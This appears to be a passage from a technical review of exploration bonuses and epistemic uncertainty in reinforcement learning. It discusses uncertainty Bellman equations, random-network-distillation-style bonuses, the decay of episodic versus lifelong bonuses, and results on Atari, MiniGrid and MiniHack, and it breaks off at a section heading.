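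O'Donoghue and colleagues describe their method as a heuristic for Atari games, since the games revisit states and the policy keeps changing. They computed the local estimate ν with an elliptical formula on the features in the value network's last layer, and trained an extra output to predict u. A comparison agent added the square root of ν to its reward. Across 57 games, its median score was 77% of a human expert's, close to the 79% reached by an agent without any uncertainty estimate. The agent that learned u one step at a time reached 95%, and a version that accumulated uncertainty over 150 steps before each update reached 126%. These results favour passing back variances, but the comparison agent explored partly by random actions, while the agents that learned u used Thompson sampling. The experimenters also tuned the scale of the uncertainty, so the scores are weak evidence about whether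 its size was right.

### Removing the excess

Luis, Bottero and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Based Uncertainty in Value Functions*, replace the bound with an equality. They build on a tighter bound by Zhou and colleagues (2020), whose local uncertainty is

w(s) = Var(Σ π(a | s) P(s′ | s, a) V̄(s′))

Here V̄(s′) is the average value of the next state under the posterior, and the variance is over possible transition probabilities. This removes the error in the door example. Both rooms have the same average value, so uncertainty about the odds contributes nothing.

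The remaining error is in how uncertain values are combined. Suppose an action leads to one of two rooms, each with a known probability of 1/2. The rooms' values are unknown and independent, each with variance 1. The action's value is the average of the rooms' values, so its variance is 1/2. Zhou's equation instead averages the variances and gives 1, because it does not account for the chance that one room is better than expected and the other worse.

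Luis and colleagues subtract a correction for this. Their exact equation for the variance U is

U(s) = γ²(w(s) − g(s)) + γ² Σ π(a | s) p̄(s′ | s, a) U(s′)

The term g is the average, over possible worlds, of the variance across next states in V(s′) − V̄(s′), the error in the average value. In the example, g is 1/2 and w is 0, so with γ = 1 the equation gives U = −1/2 + 1 = 1/2, which is the correct value.

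The local uncertainty w − g can therefore be negative, unlike an ordinary exploration bonus. The correction g is zero if the environment and the policy are both deterministic, or if there is no uncertainty about the next values. In a small example with four possible worlds, Zhou's bound on the variance is 21.3, which is 36% above the exact variance of 15.7. An exploration bonus based on the standard deviation would be only about 16% too large.

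The equality requires the same assumptions of independent transitions and no repeated states. When these assumptions fail, the solution can be a negative variance, so Luis and colleagues usually set negative local uncertainties to zero. The result is no longer exact, but where the theory applies, it is still a tighter bound than Zhou's.

They tested the method by choosing policies with the highest sum of average value and λ√U. In the deterministic DeepSea grid, their agent had lower regret over 1,000 episodes than agents using Zhou's bound, Thompson sampling or the variance among the values of five sampled worlds. The correction is not zero there, because the agent's prior allows for random transitions. However, in a grid of width L, all the agents counted each observed transition L times, which shrinks the posterior faster. This shortcut is reasonable when one observation shows where an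 action always leads, but the test therefore did not use the uncertainty given by the original prior and data.

The same method won in a task with seven connected rooms, where actions occasionally misfire and the agent can revisit states. Luis and colleagues attribute the poor result of the five-world variance to its larger estimates. That explanation raises a problem for their equation, because the variance among worlds drawn from the posterior directly estimates the quantity U is meant to equal. Either U was too small in a task that breaks its assumptions, or noise from using only five samples inflated the five-world variance when the agent picked the policy with the highest sum, and lower regret doesn't show which estimate was more accurate.

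With neural networks, the gains were smaller. On a pendulum task with rare rewards and three levels of noise, the method mostly learned faster than the alternatives, but an agent that averaged its value estimates and used no bonus also did well. There was some improvement on three simulated walking and running tasks, but Luis and colleagues decline to draw broad conclusions from it.

### Learning to copy a random value function

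These equations require a local estimate and a second calculation to carry it back to earlier steps. An ensemble of value functions can do both at once. Each network in the ensemble is usually trained by temporal-difference learning, which moves Q(s, a) towards r + γQ(s′, a′), the observed reward plus the network's own discounted estimate for the next step.

The estimated value of the next state is uncertain too. *Exploration via Epistemic Value Estimation* explains that predicting the sum of k observed rewards and an estimated value captures only the uncertainty of the first k steps. If every member of an ensemble used the same estimate for the next state, they could all agree on an untested target, so each member needs its own estimate. *Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2022) adds that learned values can be uncertain even when the agent has a perfect model of the environment, because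 the value network has trained on limited data.

Zanger, Weltevrede and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties*, get a similar signal from one model. As in RND, a network u learns to copy a fixed random network g. But u never trains on g's output directly. It learns by temporal differences from an artificial reward,

g(s, a) − γg(s′, a′)

For this reward, g is the correct value function, because adding γg(s′, a′) to the reward gives g(s, a). If the data cover everywhere the policy goes, u can recover g. The uncertainty is the squared difference between u and g. The method is "universal" because both networks also receive a description of the policy, so the same state can have different uncertainty under different policies.

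Let e be the difference u − g. After u has fitted a deterministic transition,

e(s, a) = γe(s′, a′)

The artificial reward cancels, so only the error from the next step remains. In one illustration, the data come from a policy that always takes action a along a chain, but the policy under evaluation switches to an untried action b in the third state. With γ = 0.7, the error in the second state is 0.7 times the error for b, and the error in the first state is 0.49 times the error for b. RND would eventually give no bonus to the familiar action in either of those states, although the agent has no data on what happens after b.

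The squared error shrinks by γ² per step, as in the uncertainty Bellman equation. When the next state is random and the data cover the possible outcomes, u averages the signed errors, so they can cancel. For the two rooms with independent values, this gives half the variance of one room's value, as the exact equation does.

Zanger and colleagues prove that, for infinitely wide networks trained to convergence, half the expected squared error equals the variance of an ensemble of value functions. The proof extends the equivalence between RND and ensembles to temporal-difference learning. As with RND, a model with M outputs estimates this variance as precisely as M + 1 separate networks, and the variance does not depend on the rewards.

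They tested the method on GoToDoor, a grid task where an agent must open a door of a given colour. The agent learned from a fixed dataset, collected by a policy that was expert at most tasks but systematically failed at some, such as those with a door on the north wall. Before each attempt, the agent could reject a set number of door colours and was then given one of the others. With a good uncertainty estimate, it should reject the tasks where its learned policy would lead to situations the dataset doesn't cover. The table gives average returns for the smallest and largest maximum grid sizes.

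| Basis for rejecting tasks | Size 5 | Size 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 5.50 | 3.39 |
| RND | 3.94 | 2.25 |
| RND with an added prior | 10.41 | 5.64 |
| Ensemble of 3 | 8.69 | 4.64 |
| Ensemble of 15 | 10.50 | 6.09 |
| Ensemble of 35 | 10.58 | 6.53 |
| Universal value-function uncertainties | 10.54 | 6.72 |

The single model matched an ensemble of 35, and its small lead on the larger grid is within the reported margins of error. RND did worse than random rejection. Most combinations of task and grid appear in the data, so the novelty of the starting position poorly predicts what will happen later. However, the test only requires ranking uncertainties correctly at the start of an episode, and the agent did no exploring.

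### A prior function that turns into reward

Adding a fixed prior function to each network keeps an ensemble's predictions apart where there are no data. Diaz-Bone and colleagues found that this causes trouble in temporal-difference learning. Let the value be f + g, where f is trainable and g is the prior. The squared error in the usual loss is then

(r + γ(f + g)(s′, a′) − (f + g)(s, a))²

Collecting the terms that contain g shows that f is learning from a different reward:

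r + γg(s′, a′) − g(s, a)

The extra part is unrelated to the task. If the real reward is 0, γ is 0.99, and the prior is 0.8 at the current step and −0.6 at the next, f trains on a reward of about −1.39. In a task with rare rewards, f could be learning mostly from this false reward.

The false reward is the negative of the artificial reward in universal value-function uncertainties. The network in that method has to learn only the artificial reward, whereas f has to learn the false reward mixed with the real one. The mixture does harm because temporal-difference learning copies errors from one estimate to the next. With perfect learning and enough data it would do none, since the discounted false rewards along a path add up to −g(s, a), which cancels when the agent adds the prior back.

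The false reward is harder to learn when the prior changes more quickly. For a Fourier prior with variance 1, successive inputs 0.5 apart and γ = 0.99, the false reward has a standard deviation of about 0.9 if the length scale ℓ is 0.5, but only about 0.1 if ℓ is 5. A smoother prior produces a smaller false reward, but it also preserves less uncertainty in small gaps between data.

### Three losses in place of one

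Diaz-Bone and colleagues split the trainable part into three networks, so that the value is

Q(s, a, z) = b(s, a) + h(s, a, z) + c(s, a, z) + g(s, a, z)

The index z selects one of several priors. Each network has its own term in the loss:

- The base network b minimises (r + γb(s′, a′) − b(s, a))². This is ordinary temporal-difference learning from the real reward, and the prior does not appear in it.
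- The corrector c minimises (c(s, a, z) + g(s, a, z))². It learns to cancel the prior at inputs in the data. The remainder, c + g, is close to zero there and can stay large elsewhere.
- The residual network h minimises (γ(g + c + h)(s′, a′, z) − h(s, a, z))². It carries the remainder back from later steps.

In the terms for b and h, the next-step values come from slowly updated copies of the networks, which the update treats as fixed.

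The ordinary loss equals the sum of these terms plus products of their errors, so one network's error can cancel another's. For example, if the base network and the corrector each have an error of 1 and h has none, the ordinary loss is zero. The separated loss is 2, so minimising it still requires reducing both errors. With sufficiently flexible networks and the same fixed targets, anything that minimises the separated loss also minimises the ordinary one, but the reverse is not true.

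Once h has converged, the uncertain part of the value is

(h + c + g)(s, a, z) = E[Σ γᵗ(c + g)(sₜ, aₜ, z)]

The expected discounted sum of the remainder over future steps is its value function. If the only unfamiliar input is three steps ahead and has a remainder of 0.5, it contributes about 0.485 to the current value when the discount factor γ is 0.99.

Because each z keeps the signs of its remainders, the method doesn't have to assume that errors are independent. Suppose 100 future steps each have a remainder with standard deviation 0.1 across the values of z, and ignore discounting. The sum of the remainders has a standard deviation of 1 if they are independent, but 10 if each z gives the same remainder at every step. Whether the correlations between steps match what the agent knows depends on the prior.

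For exploration, however, Diaz-Bone and colleagues replace c + g with its absolute value, because they found this gave a stronger and more stable signal. Absolute values can't cancel when summed, so if the 100 independent remainders are Gaussian, their absolute values add up to about 8 on average, while the correct standard deviation is 1.0. This change therefore brings back much of the error that the uncertainty Bellman equation was meant to remove.

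Even the signed version leaves out some epistemic uncertainty. The remainder at a visited input goes to zero no matter how noisy the reward is, as with a fully trained RND, and the base network has no spread of its own.

### Testing on frozen policies

To isolate the effect of the separated loss, Diaz-Bone and colleagues froze partly trained policies for the cart-and-pole task and the cheetah, a running robot. They then trained only the value networks for two million steps, with either the ordinary or the separated loss. They repeated this with three random seeds and Fourier priors of five length scales, from 0.5 to 10.

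The 120 test states for each task came from six starting configurations, each with 20 values of one velocity. Some were common under the policy, and others were extreme, such as a cheetah on its back. The reference values were averages of 16 Monte Carlo runs. Visit density separated familiar states from unfamiliar ones.

On the cart-and-pole task, the separated loss improved both the AUROC for detecting unfamiliar states and the correlation between uncertainty and error across the length scales. Plots for ℓ = 1 show differences that may explain this. With the ordinary loss, uncertainty was nearly the same everywhere and the predicted values were slightly too high. With the separated loss, uncertainty fell in the states the policy often visited and stayed high in the others, and the values were closer to the Monte Carlo averages.

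The result on the cheetah was less general, with both measures improving only for length scales of 2.5 and above. At shorter length scales, the ordinary loss greatly overestimated the value of the starting state, as expected if fast-changing priors leak the most false reward. But removing the leak was not enough to improve both uncertainty measures there. One likely reason is that the corrector also has difficulty cancelling such priors. Diaz-Bone and colleagues give this explanation for the cheetah's exploration results, where a smoother prior worked best. If the corrector cannot cancel the prior in familiar states, those states still look uncertain.

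This is good evidence that the ordinary loss can spoil an otherwise useful signal, but it comes from two tasks and three seeds. The test states also come in groups of 20 that differ in only one velocity, so they are less varied than one might expect from their number. Neither AUROC nor correlation measures whether the predicted uncertainty is the right size. The plotted bands show one predicted standard deviation and are not calibrated intervals, and the test did not measure how often they contained the reference value. Both methods still predicted values poorly in parts of the rarely visited regions.

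## What happens to bonuses as training goes on?

Uncertainty is easier to test when the policy is frozen, but in real exploration the data, the policy and the bonus all change together. Ideally, the bonus falls at the same rate as the agent's knowledge grows. It should drop to zero after one try if that try reveals everything, and more slowly if outcomes are noisy.

A shrinking bonus is a problem only if the agent hasn't yet learned what the bonus was meant to help it learn. Noise can cause the opposite problem by keeping a bonus high forever. Some agents also fail to follow a correct bonus. Designers sometimes keep a bonus from fading on purpose.

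### Bonuses that disappear too soon

*Interesting Object, Curious Agent* (Parisi, Dean et al., 2021) tracked the average size of several bonuses in MiniGrid, a set of grid worlds where the layout changes every episode and the agent sees only the 7 × 7 tiles in front of it. The agents trained on the bonus alone, with no task reward. The error of random network distillation (RND) and the prediction error in features learned by predicting actions both shrank quickly. A count-based bonus of 1/√N shrank less, and mainly in a task where many states look alike.

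Parisi and colleagues attribute the fast decline to MiniGrid being so simple that the networks learned its rules before the policy had time to explore. Much of the decline in prediction error may reflect a real drop in uncertainty, because walking, turning and opening doors work the same way on every map. But an agent that has learned these rules still doesn't know where the goal is on a new map. RND's error can fall because the network generalises. Small views of walls and floor recur from map to map, so a room the agent has never entered may look like many it has seen.

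Once a bonus has vanished, an agent without a task reward has nothing to learn from, because every policy is equally good when all rewards are zero. In a task with several rooms and unlocked doors, Parisi and colleagues trained count-based agents with and without occasional random resets of the counts. Without resets, the final policy chose its actions almost at random, with 98% of the maximum entropy, compared with 86% with resets. It solved 5.9% of episodes across ten test tasks, compared with 9.7% with resets. An agent with a task reward may be less affected, since it can still learn from that reward once it has found it.

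### Changing the rate of decline

Schäfer, Christianos and colleagues (2022), in *Decoupled Reinforcement Learning to Stabilise Intrinsically-Motivated Exploration*, varied how quickly bonuses decay. They used a 10 × 10 DeepSea grid and a corridor task called Hallway, and trained each agent for 100,000 episodes. For bonuses based on a network's error, they varied that network's learning rate between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻³.

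The linear RND example shows roughly how wide this range is. Each visit multiplies the squared error by (1 − η)², where η is the learning rate. At the lowest rate, 99.98% of the squared error remains after 100,000 visits. At the highest, it halves about every 350 visits. Real networks and training methods behave differently, but the tests ranged from bonuses that hardly change to bonuses that soon disappear.

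Bonuses disrupted training when they declined slowly and had too little effect on exploration when they vanished quickly. A bonus that tracked the agent's knowledge would not depend on the learning rate.

For count-based bonuses, Schäfer and colleagues changed the amount c that each visit adds to the count, from 0.01 to 100. They describe this as another test of the rate of decline, but if the count starts at zero, the bonus after n visits is

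1/√(cn) = (1/√c) × (1/√n)

Changing c then has the same effect as changing the weight λ. It scales the bonus by a factor of 0.1 to 10, but the bonus still halves whenever the number of visits quadruples. Only the learning-rate test separates how fast the bonus declines from how large it is.

The size of a bonus still determines how long it can draw the agent away from the task. In Hallway, the goal is ten cells to the right of the start, with ten empty cells beyond it, and an episode lasts 20 steps. The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and another 1 for staying there for the remaining ten steps. Moving right and staying carry the same small penalty. If the bonus at the goal is already negligible, and ignoring discounting, continuing through the empty cells gives the agent a higher total of reward and bonus as long as the bonuses there average more than 0.1. This holds for 100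 visits to each cell with c = 1, for 10,000 with c = 0.01, and for only one with c = 100.

In DeepSea, the reward lies at the far edge of the grid, so a bonus that lasts too long still sends the agent in a useful direction. Schäfer and colleagues designed Hallway so that exploring conflicts with collecting the reward. In that environment, all their agents were very sensitive to the size of the bonus and its rate of decline.

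Researchers disagree about how fast the bonus fades, even for one method in one family of tasks. Andres, Villar-Rodriguez and Del Ser (2022) also used MiniGrid in *An Evaluation Study of Intrinsic Motivation Techniques applied to Reinforcement Learning*, but they suggest that RND's bonus declines slowly compared with others. They inferred this from the agents' performance, whereas Parisi and colleagues plotted the bonuses themselves. The two teams also used different learning algorithms, so both could be right about their own agents.

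Andres and colleagues also tried making bonuses fade faster. They multiplied λ by the ratio of the agent's latest total bonus to its average total so far, capped at 1. In a task that requires finding a key and unlocking a door, the RND agent reached the optimal score after 6.0 million steps instead of 10.8 million. In their hardest task, it did not succeed within 50 million steps with or without the extra fading. These are averages of only three runs, but they suggest that RND's bonus declined too slowly on its own in the easier task.

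### When the agent loses its way back

A bonus can be correct everywhere and still fail to bring the agent back to unfinished places. *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga et al., 2019) calls this problem detachment. Suppose an agent starts between two long mazes. It explores half of the west maze, using up the bonuses along the way. Then, by chance, it wanders into the east maze and explores all of it. The far half of the west maze still has large bonuses, but almost none remain on the route to it.

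In principle, the value function carries the distant bonus back along the route, but discounting weakens it. With γ = 0.99, a bonus of 1 that is 300 steps away adds only about 0.049 to the value at the start. A bonus of 0.06 at a familiar state three steps away adds about 0.058, so an agent that can collect only one of them in an episode prefers the familiar state, even if both bonuses are exactly right.

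While the agent trains on the east maze, a neural network may also forget its values for the west maze and the policy that led through it. The agent would then have to rediscover the route through random actions, with no bonus along the way. Go-Explore avoids this by keeping an archive of places the agent has reached and returning the agent to one of them before exploring again.

### Bonuses that go out of date

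Many agents keep past transitions in a replay memory and train on them repeatedly. If the memory also stores each visit's bonus, the stored value gradually goes out of date. Suppose a state has had 100 visits and the bonus at the nth visit was 1/√n. The current bonus is 0.1, but the average of the 100 stored bonuses is about 0.19. For large counts, the stored average is close to twice the current bonus, so a smaller λ could correct most of the error.

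No such correction works for a bonus that declines exponentially. In the linear RND example with η = 0.1, the stored errors average 5% of the initial error after 100 visits, while the current error is less than a billionth of it. An agent trained on the stored errors would therefore keep learning from a bonus that is now almost zero.

An agent can avoid this by storing only the observations and real rewards, then recalculating the bonus at each update. Diaz-Bone and colleagues do this with their uncertainty signal. But values learned from earlier bonuses still take time to change. *Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL* (2020) points out that the bonus for reaching a new area persists in the estimate of Q. If each update moves a value a tenth of the way towards its target, it takes 22 updates to remove 90% of the contribution of a bonus that has vanished. Until then, the agent may keep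 returning to a place where it has nothing left to learn.

Another difficulty is that the agent's observations usually don't show why a bonus has changed. The same image may earn a bonus of 1 early in training and 0.1 later, with nothing in the image to explain the difference. Creus Castanyer, Romoff and Berseth (2023), in *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives*, give the agent an encoding of the statistics behind the bonus, such as its visit counts, as an extra input, so that the bonus is a fixed function of the agent's inputs. In their experiments, this improved exploration with count-based bonuses, pseudo-counts and rewards for visiting states evenly.

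Parisi and colleagues, by contrast, argue that changes in the bonus cause little trouble in practice because they are slow. That is plausible for visit counts, but less so for the two network-based bonuses whose rapid decline they themselves report.

Schäfer and colleagues instead train two policies. One explores, using the sum of reward and bonus, while the other learns from the same data using only the real reward, so its goal stays the same however fast the bonus fades. In the small DeepSea grid, two of their three versions gave good results over a wider range of bonus sizes than ordinary agents did. However, the second policy learns from actions it might not have chosen, and its learning often became unstable when the two policies diverged.

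### Networks that stop adapting

As an agent explores, the most useful place to go next keeps changing, so its networks have to keep learning new values and behaviour. Neural networks trained for a long time on changing targets can lose the ability to learn new things, which researchers call loss of plasticity.

Diaz-Bone and colleagues tested its effect on exploration in a U-shaped maze with no task reward, where the agent had to explore one arm and then switch to the other. The exploration policy followed the novelty signal that the method's residual network propagates back from later steps.

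Every 50,000 steps, the team partly reset the residual network and the exploration policy by replacing each weight with

(1 − κ) × trained weight + κ × new random weight

They tried five values of κ, from 0 (no resets) to 0.75, with five runs of 4 million steps for each value. Stronger resets made the agent cover substantially more of the maze.

Maps from two individual runs illustrate the difference. After 250,000 steps, the agent with resets (κ = 0.5) and the agent without them had both explored the area around the start. After 500,000 steps, the agent with resets had moved into the other corridor, and its residual network was passing back the novelty there. The agent without resets was still in the area it had already explored, although much of the maze remained unvisited.

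To measure plasticity, Diaz-Bone and colleagues counted dormant neurons, whose average activation is at most 5% of their layer's average. The share of dormant neurons in the exploration policy grew during training without resets and stayed lower with them. But even when moderate resets reduced the share almost to zero, the agent could still leave much of the maze unexplored, so dormant neurons do not fully explain why the agents got stuck.

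The experiment also doesn't show which network caused the problem, since the team reset both at the same time. Replacing part of a policy with random weights also changes how the agent behaves, which could help it leave a familiar corridor even if its networks had lost no plasticity. The result is good evidence that resets help an agent follow a moving novelty signal in this maze, but weaker evidence about why they help.

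The benefit of resets also depends on the environment. When Diaz-Bone and colleagues removed one part of their method at a time, resets mattered most in a spiral maze, where the unexplored area keeps moving. They mattered less for the simulated cheetah, where producing a good novelty signal was harder.

### Starting again every episode

Some bonuses don't vanish because they measure novelty only within the current episode. A simple episodic bonus is 1 the first time the agent reaches a state in an episode and 0 after that. A state the agent has visited in a million earlier episodes gets the same bonus as one it has never seen, so an episodic bonus cannot represent what the agent has learned over its lifetime.

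In *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs*, Henaff, Jiang and Raileanu (2023) compared this bonus with a lifelong bonus of 1/√N, where N is the number of visits over all of training. They used MiniHack dungeon tasks and varied how many different maps the agent encountered. They counted either positions or the game's text messages. The table gives the average reward over five runs and includes some results for the product of the two bonuses.

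| Task | Number of maps | Counted | Lifelong | Episodic | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rooms with lava walls | 1 | Positions | 0.99 | 0.83 | – |
| Rooms with lava walls | 3 | Positions | 0.59 | 0.92 | – |
| Rooms with lava walls | 10 | Positions | 0.02 | 0.78 | – |
| Rooms with lava walls | New every episode | Positions | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Corridors | 1 | Positions | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.91 |
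| Key and locked room | New every episode | Messages | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Rooms with lava walls | New every episode | Messages | 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.97 |

When the map changes each episode, a lifelong count of positions overstates what the agent knows. After many episodes, the bonus for the top left corner has almost disappeared, although the goal may be there on the current map. Each new map makes the contents of every position unknown again, so the episodic bonus is the better measure of epistemic uncertainty.

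Messages are different because they mean the same thing on every map. A message that a door has opened is a sign of progress wherever it appears, so what the agent learns about it on one map applies on other maps. Henaff and colleagues generalise this by comparing the best return the agent can still get from states that share a position or message on different maps. They argue that a lifelong bonus works when this return changes little between maps and fails when it changes a lot.

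Suppose the corridor task has ten corridors, each takes a whole episode to cross, and only one leads to a reward. An agent with an episodic bonus earns the same total bonus in each, so it has no reason to switch and only a 1 in 10 chance of settling on the right one. A lifelong bonus falls in the corridor the agent has already crossed and stays high in the other nine.

Parisi and colleagues give an even simpler example. An agent starts in state A and can go to B or D. From B it can alternate between B and C, but once in D it must stay there. Suppose the bonus for the nth visit to a state in an episode is 1/n. Over six steps after leaving A, alternating between B and C earns 2 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3), or about 3.7, while staying at D earns about 2.5. The policy that maximizes the bonus therefore chooses B in every episode and never visits D. With lifelong counts, D would be the better choice by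 the second episode.

They reset the counts at random, with a probability of 0.001 at each step, instead of at the start of each episode. The counts can then preserve D's novelty from one episode to the next, and the bonus never vanishes permanently. But this bonus does not measure lifelong knowledge either. A state where the agent spends 1% of its time has had about ten visits since the last reset, on average, whether training has lasted a hundred thousand steps or a hundred million.

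### Combining lifelong and episodic bonuses

Henaff and colleagues tried multiplying count-based episodic and lifelong bonuses in four tasks, and it worked well in all of them. The episodic bonus encourages the agent to visit states it hasn't yet visited in the current episode, and the lifelong bonus distinguishes states the agent has never visited from those it visited long ago.

Adding a lifelong bonus to an episodic one works less well late in training, because the lifelong bonus shrinks and the episodic one does not. For example, if an agent has visited one state 100 times and another 10,000 times over its lifetime, their lifelong bonuses are 0.1 and 0.01. If it has not yet reached either state in the current episode, adding an episodic bonus of 1 gives 1.1 and 1.01, which are nearly equal, whereas multiplying by 1 preserves the tenfold difference. Across 16 MiniHack tasks, adding a lifelong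 bonus to the elliptical episodic bonus did not meaningfully improve results. Multiplying the elliptical bonus by RND's error raised the median score significantly.

The pattern was similar with images. In Habitat, a simulator of realistic indoor spaces that differ between episodes, the elliptical episodic bonus did well and RND did poorly. In Montezuma's Revenge, where every episode has the same world, the result was the opposite. The product of the two bonuses almost matched RND in Montezuma's Revenge, but in Habitat it did better than RND and worse than the episodic bonus.

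Andres and colleagues found that episodic counts also helped in MiniGrid, where maps change every episode. They divided each bonus by the square root of the number of visits in the current episode. With this change, the count-based and RND agents solved the hardest task in 33.2 and 18.5 million steps, respectively. Without it, neither agent solved the task within 50 million steps.

Giving the bonus only on the first visit in an episode sped up learning in several tasks, but it stopped the count-based agent from solving a ten-room task within 20 million steps. Without this restriction, the agent had needed only 1.9 million.

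### Novelty and memory

An episodic bonus makes the agent gather information, but the agent also has to remember it. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, 2026) tested two episodic bonuses on agents with six networks, five of which had some form of memory. The bonuses were the elliptical bonus and NovelD, which rewards an increase in RND's error from one observation to the next, but only if the agent is seeing the later observation for the first time in that episode.

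In one task, the agent had to find an invisible path through a grid. A step off the path sent it back to the start, but the path stayed the same throughout the episode, so an agent that remembered its mistakes could learn from them. When the agent was rewarded only for success, adding the elliptical bonus raised the success rate from 0.16 to 0.56 for RetNet, a network with a strong memory for sequences. The rate rose only from 0.14 to 0.17 for the LSTM, an older kind of memory network, and fell from 0.06 to zero for a network with no memory.

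Both bonuses depend only on what the agent observes, not on what it remembers. If an agent visits a tile and forgets what happened there, the bonus still falls. For such an agent, novelty declines faster than knowledge grows, even if the bonus measures novelty perfectly.

Malegaonkar and colleagues also varied the reward while keeping the task the same. The table gives RetNet's success rates over the last fifth of training, averaged over ten runs.

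| Reward | No bonus | Elliptical bonus | NovelD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | 0.16 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| Success, with a small cost for leaving the path | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Success, plus a tiny reward for returning to known tiles | 0.07 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Success, plus a reward for progress along the path | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.78 |

The small penalty for stepping off the path does not change the best policy, because an agent that knows the path never incurs it. But without a bonus, agents learned to stay on tiles they knew were safe and never reached the goal. Either bonus made RetNet explore again, although the elliptical bonus averaged 2.6 times the penalty and the NovelD bonus only 0.3 times.

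The elliptical bonus hurt performance when the reward already guided the agent along the path. Malegaonkar and colleagues attribute this to the bonus adding a novelty signal at every step, which interferes with the reward signal, whereas NovelD gives a bonus only on first visits. But NovelD also depends on RND's lifelong error, which tends to shrink during training. Its advantage could therefore come partly from its bonus shrinking over time, and the study included no purely lifelong bonus that might separate the two explanations.

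The effect of a bonus also depends on whether the agent can choose what it learns. In a second task, the agent had to look for an object near the start and remember it to choose the correct turn at a distant junction. The elliptical bonus raised the LSTM's success rate from 0.50 (chance) to 0.98. In a third task, the agent received a sequence of ten symbols on a fixed schedule and had to repeat them in reverse. Its actions could not change which symbols it saw, and neither bonus changed any network's success rate by more than 0.08.

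## Do better-calibrated bonuses make agents explore better?

Few experiments measure both how accurate a bonus is and how well an agent explores with it, so most of the evidence is indirect. It comes from comparisons of whole agents, small environments where an agent can compute its posterior exactly, and proofs about what the best possible agent would do under a given bonus.

### Seven hard Atari games

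Much of the early evidence for exploration bonuses came from the game Montezuma's Revenge. Bellemare and colleagues took their agent's success there as a strong indicator that pseudo-counts are useful for exploration. Other teams then reported higher scores, but they used different learning algorithms and amounts of training, so it was unclear how much the bonuses contributed.

Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021), in *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, removed most of these differences. They combined the same learning algorithm, Rainbow, with each of four bonuses and tuned each bonus on Montezuma's Revenge. They also trained a comparison agent with no bonus. It used ε-greedy exploration, taking a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise the action with the highest estimated value. The table gives scores after 50 million frames in the seven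 games that Bellemare and colleagues classed as the hardest to explore.

| Game | ε-greedy | CTS pseudo-count | PixelCNN pseudo-count | RND | Error in learned features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 553 | 2,550 | 2,529 | 2,790 | 1,161 |
| Gravitar | 1,148 | 636 | 954 | 991 | 951 |
| Private Eye | 128 | 949 | 680 | 320 | 12,156 |
| Venture | 1,460 | 1,118 | 1,426 | 1,435 | 1,443 |
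| Solaris | 2,273 | 1,921 | 1,444 | 2,347 | 2,076 |
| Pitfall! | −4 | −14 | −10 | −4 | −13 |
| Freeway | 33 | 33 | 33 | 33 | 33 |

After 200 million frames, RND and both pseudo-counts averaged scores close to 5,000 in Montezuma's Revenge, far above ε-greedy. Ali Taïga and colleagues saw no advantage for the bonuses in the other six games, despite a high early score in Private Eye for prediction error in learned features, and ε-greedy was clearly better in Gravitar. Across all 60 Atari games, the bonuses helped in a few and did about as much harm in others.

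The team tested two possible explanations. The first was that tuning on Montezuma's Revenge had made the bonuses too strong for easier games, so they retuned CTS and RND on five other games. The best weight for CTS fell to a fifth of its earlier value, while the best weight for RND did not change. Scores rose in the tuning games, but neither bonus did better on easy games outside that set. The second was that the agents needed more data, but after a billion frames most scores in the hard games had levelled off or fallen, with RND in Montezuma's Revenge the clearest exception.

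A bonus may help less when the learning algorithm is stronger. Bellemare and colleagues reported quick progress in Venture when they added pseudo-counts to an older algorithm, but Rainbow did just as well there with ε-greedy. Ali Taïga and colleagues suggest that Rainbow's replay memory is one reason. It can replay a rare, important transition often, so the agent can learn from it without collecting more examples.

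It is less clear what this implies about calibration, because the team compared scores, not the accuracy of the bonuses. PixelCNN's bonuses were less accurate than RND's in the grid test by Lobel and colleagues, yet the two did about equally well in Montezuma's Revenge. Tuning the weight on a bonus can hide such differences. The best weight was 0.0005 for CTS and 0.1 for PixelCNN, although both bonuses should equal 1/√N. If both had been the right size, the same weight would probably have worked for both.

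### Accurate counts in noisy environments

The Coin Flip Network allows a more direct test, because Lobel and colleagues measured the accuracy of its bonus and the performance of its agent in the same grid. The agent starts in one corner and receives a reward of 1 if it reaches the opposite corner within 150 steps. When every action had its intended effect, the Coin Flip Network agent did better than agents with PixelCNN or no bonus, but only about as well as one with RND, whose bonuses were far more scattered.

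In such a grid, the agent learns everything about an action from one try, so an accurate count helps little. It helps more when outcomes are random. Suppose a door opens on one try in ten. The probability that the agent's first 20 tries all fail is 0.9^20, or about 12%. After those failures, a bonus of 1/√n is still 22% of its initial size, but the error in the linear RND example with η = 0.1 has fallen to about 1.5%. An agent with the RND bonus therefore has almost no incentive to keep trying the door, even though it has never seen it open.

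Lobel and colleagues made the grid noisy by sometimes replacing the agent's chosen action with a random one. The Coin Flip Network's lead over RND was larger in the noisier versions. In Montezuma's Revenge, all the exploration methods performed about equally well at the usual level of noise, where the game repeats the previous action with probability 0.25. At higher levels, the Coin Flip Network beat RND.

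This is the best experimental evidence that accuracy helps, because the theory of count-based bonuses predicts that counts matter more as noise increases. However, the team used the same settings for all the grid experiments and different ones for Montezuma's Revenge. RND's bonus fades at a rate that depends on its predictor's learning rate, so a lower learning rate might have recovered some of the lost performance. Even so, the need to retune would be a disadvantage of RND, since a bonus based on accurate counts declines at the right rate at every noise level.

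Noise doesn't explain all the Coin Flip Network's gains. Lobel and colleagues also tested it on simulated robots with rare rewards. It beat RND on six of nine tasks with a robot arm that pushes, slides or lifts objects, and tied on one. It also beat RND on four of five tasks with a walking robot or a robot hand, and its lead was largest on the two where an agent without a bonus never found any reward. Such simulators normally have deterministic physics, so the network must have had some other advantage. Its bonuses may have had less scatter, or its extra training on rarely visited states may have helped.

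One comparison within the method also gives weak evidence that accuracy helps. Storing more past visits, which lets the network count visits from further back, slightly improved its performance in Montezuma's Revenge.

### Coverage without a reward

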